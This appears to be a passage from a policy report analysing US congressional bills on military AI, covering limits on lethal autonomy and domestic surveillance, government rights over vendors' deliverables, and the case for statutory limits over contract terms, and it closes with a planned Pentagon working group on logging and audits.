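| Senate defence bill, S. 4784 | Human judgment over lethal force; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons; limits on monitoring people in the US | Out of committee in June; in talks with the House |
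| House defence bill, H.R. 8800 | Orders the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year | Passed the House; in talks with the Senate |
| Kelly's bill, S. 4682 | Records, independent testing and an incident repository | In committee; the Senate defence bill includes large parts of it |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, H.R. 9729 | Human oversight of lethal AI; a check of AI-generated targets without AI | Sent to committee in July |
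| AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113 | No domestic monitoring by AI without an individual legal basis; the Pentagon can waive some limits for a time | Introduced |

The Senate committee's AI language largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Its ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" would apply wherever the AI runs. Unlike OpenAI's cloud-only rule, it would therefore cover a cloud model that sent targets directly to a drone swarm.

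The Coons-Reed bill doesn't define appropriate judgment. Its two "levels" measure how dangerous a system would be if it failed and don't specify what a person has to do. The bill also exempts a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defense secretary finds it safer than the supervised alternatives and notifies Congress's defense committees, and no committee objects within 30 days. This would give each committee a veto, which might not survive in court because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule the executive by the vote of a single chamber.

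The surveillance ban may not cover records bought from brokers. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) summarises the committee's text as a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. The Coons-Reed version applies where there is no warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to include bought records, but the same sentence exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Buying such records is generally legal today, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the exception permits it. On this point, the contract wording that OpenAI published on 2 March is arguably stricter than the bill. Liang also found the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

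Other proposals would be easier to check. The bipartisan Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for its first five years, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). An inspector could ask to see that second source for each strike. But if the model made an error because of outdated records, the second check might repeat it.

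Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported in April that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" to prevent officers from rubber-stamping an AI weapon's decisions. A timestamped log would show violations immediately. But an officer could wait five seconds per target without reading anything, and could still approve 20 targets in 100 seconds.

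### Vendor terms in the defence bills

The defence bills could also weaken developers' rights over what they sell. According to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), both chambers' versions make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government use and modify technical material for its own purposes and share it with other contractors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) that the default would cover all deliverables unless the contractor could prove by clear and convincing evidence that narrower rights applied.

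Lawmakers seem to have had the repair of military equipment in mind, and it is unclear whether a model's weights would count as a deliverable. A developer that sells access to a cloud service can argue that it never delivers the weights. A developer that installs a copy on the Pentagon's hardware would have a harder time making that argument, so cloud hosting may protect a developer's property better than it protects the developer's usage policy.

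### Why set limits by statute?

In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of the University of Oxford argues that contracts are no substitute for public rules. Rosen points out that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards quickly, behind closed doors and without oversight from Congress. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is also only internal policy, so unlike a statute, it can be changed without a vote of Congress. President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to rewrite it.

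A statute, such as a ban on mass surveillance, would bind the Pentagon whether it used Claude, Gemini, or an open-weight model that has no developer to object. It would also narrow every "any lawful use" contract automatically, because the banned use would no longer be lawful. A developer whose classifier blocked that use would have a much better answer to the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and an embedded engineer who saw the banned use could report it as illegal conduct instead of a breach of contract.

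The Pentagon's argument that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI also supports limits set by Congress. Commanders could still object that a fixed rule will become outdated as the technology changes. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them.

Enforcement is the greater difficulty, because violations of a surveillance ban are hard to detect. Courts usually hear a challenge to surveillance only from someone who can show that it affected them, and people rarely know that they are in a secret database. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications, or was certain to. A ban on AI surveillance would probably need to require logs and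 give some body the right to read them. The Coons-Reed ban would not cover foreigners abroad, and Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's protects them from mass surveillance.

### The planned working group

On 2 March 2026, OpenAI said that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of leaders from frontier AI labs, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be an important forum on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. Nine months later, there was no public sign that it had met or published anything. It may have met in secret, or the Pentagon may have lost interest as its dispute with Anthropic grew.

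The group could do useful technical work if it meets. The labs know what a log needs to contain, the cloud providers know what their hardware can attest, and the Pentagon knows which totals it could safely release. They could agree on one format for all the models on a classified network, so that an inspector would not have to learn eight systems. But everyone OpenAI listed sells, hosts or uses the models, and so has little reason to ask for an auditor. Congress would probably have to require one.
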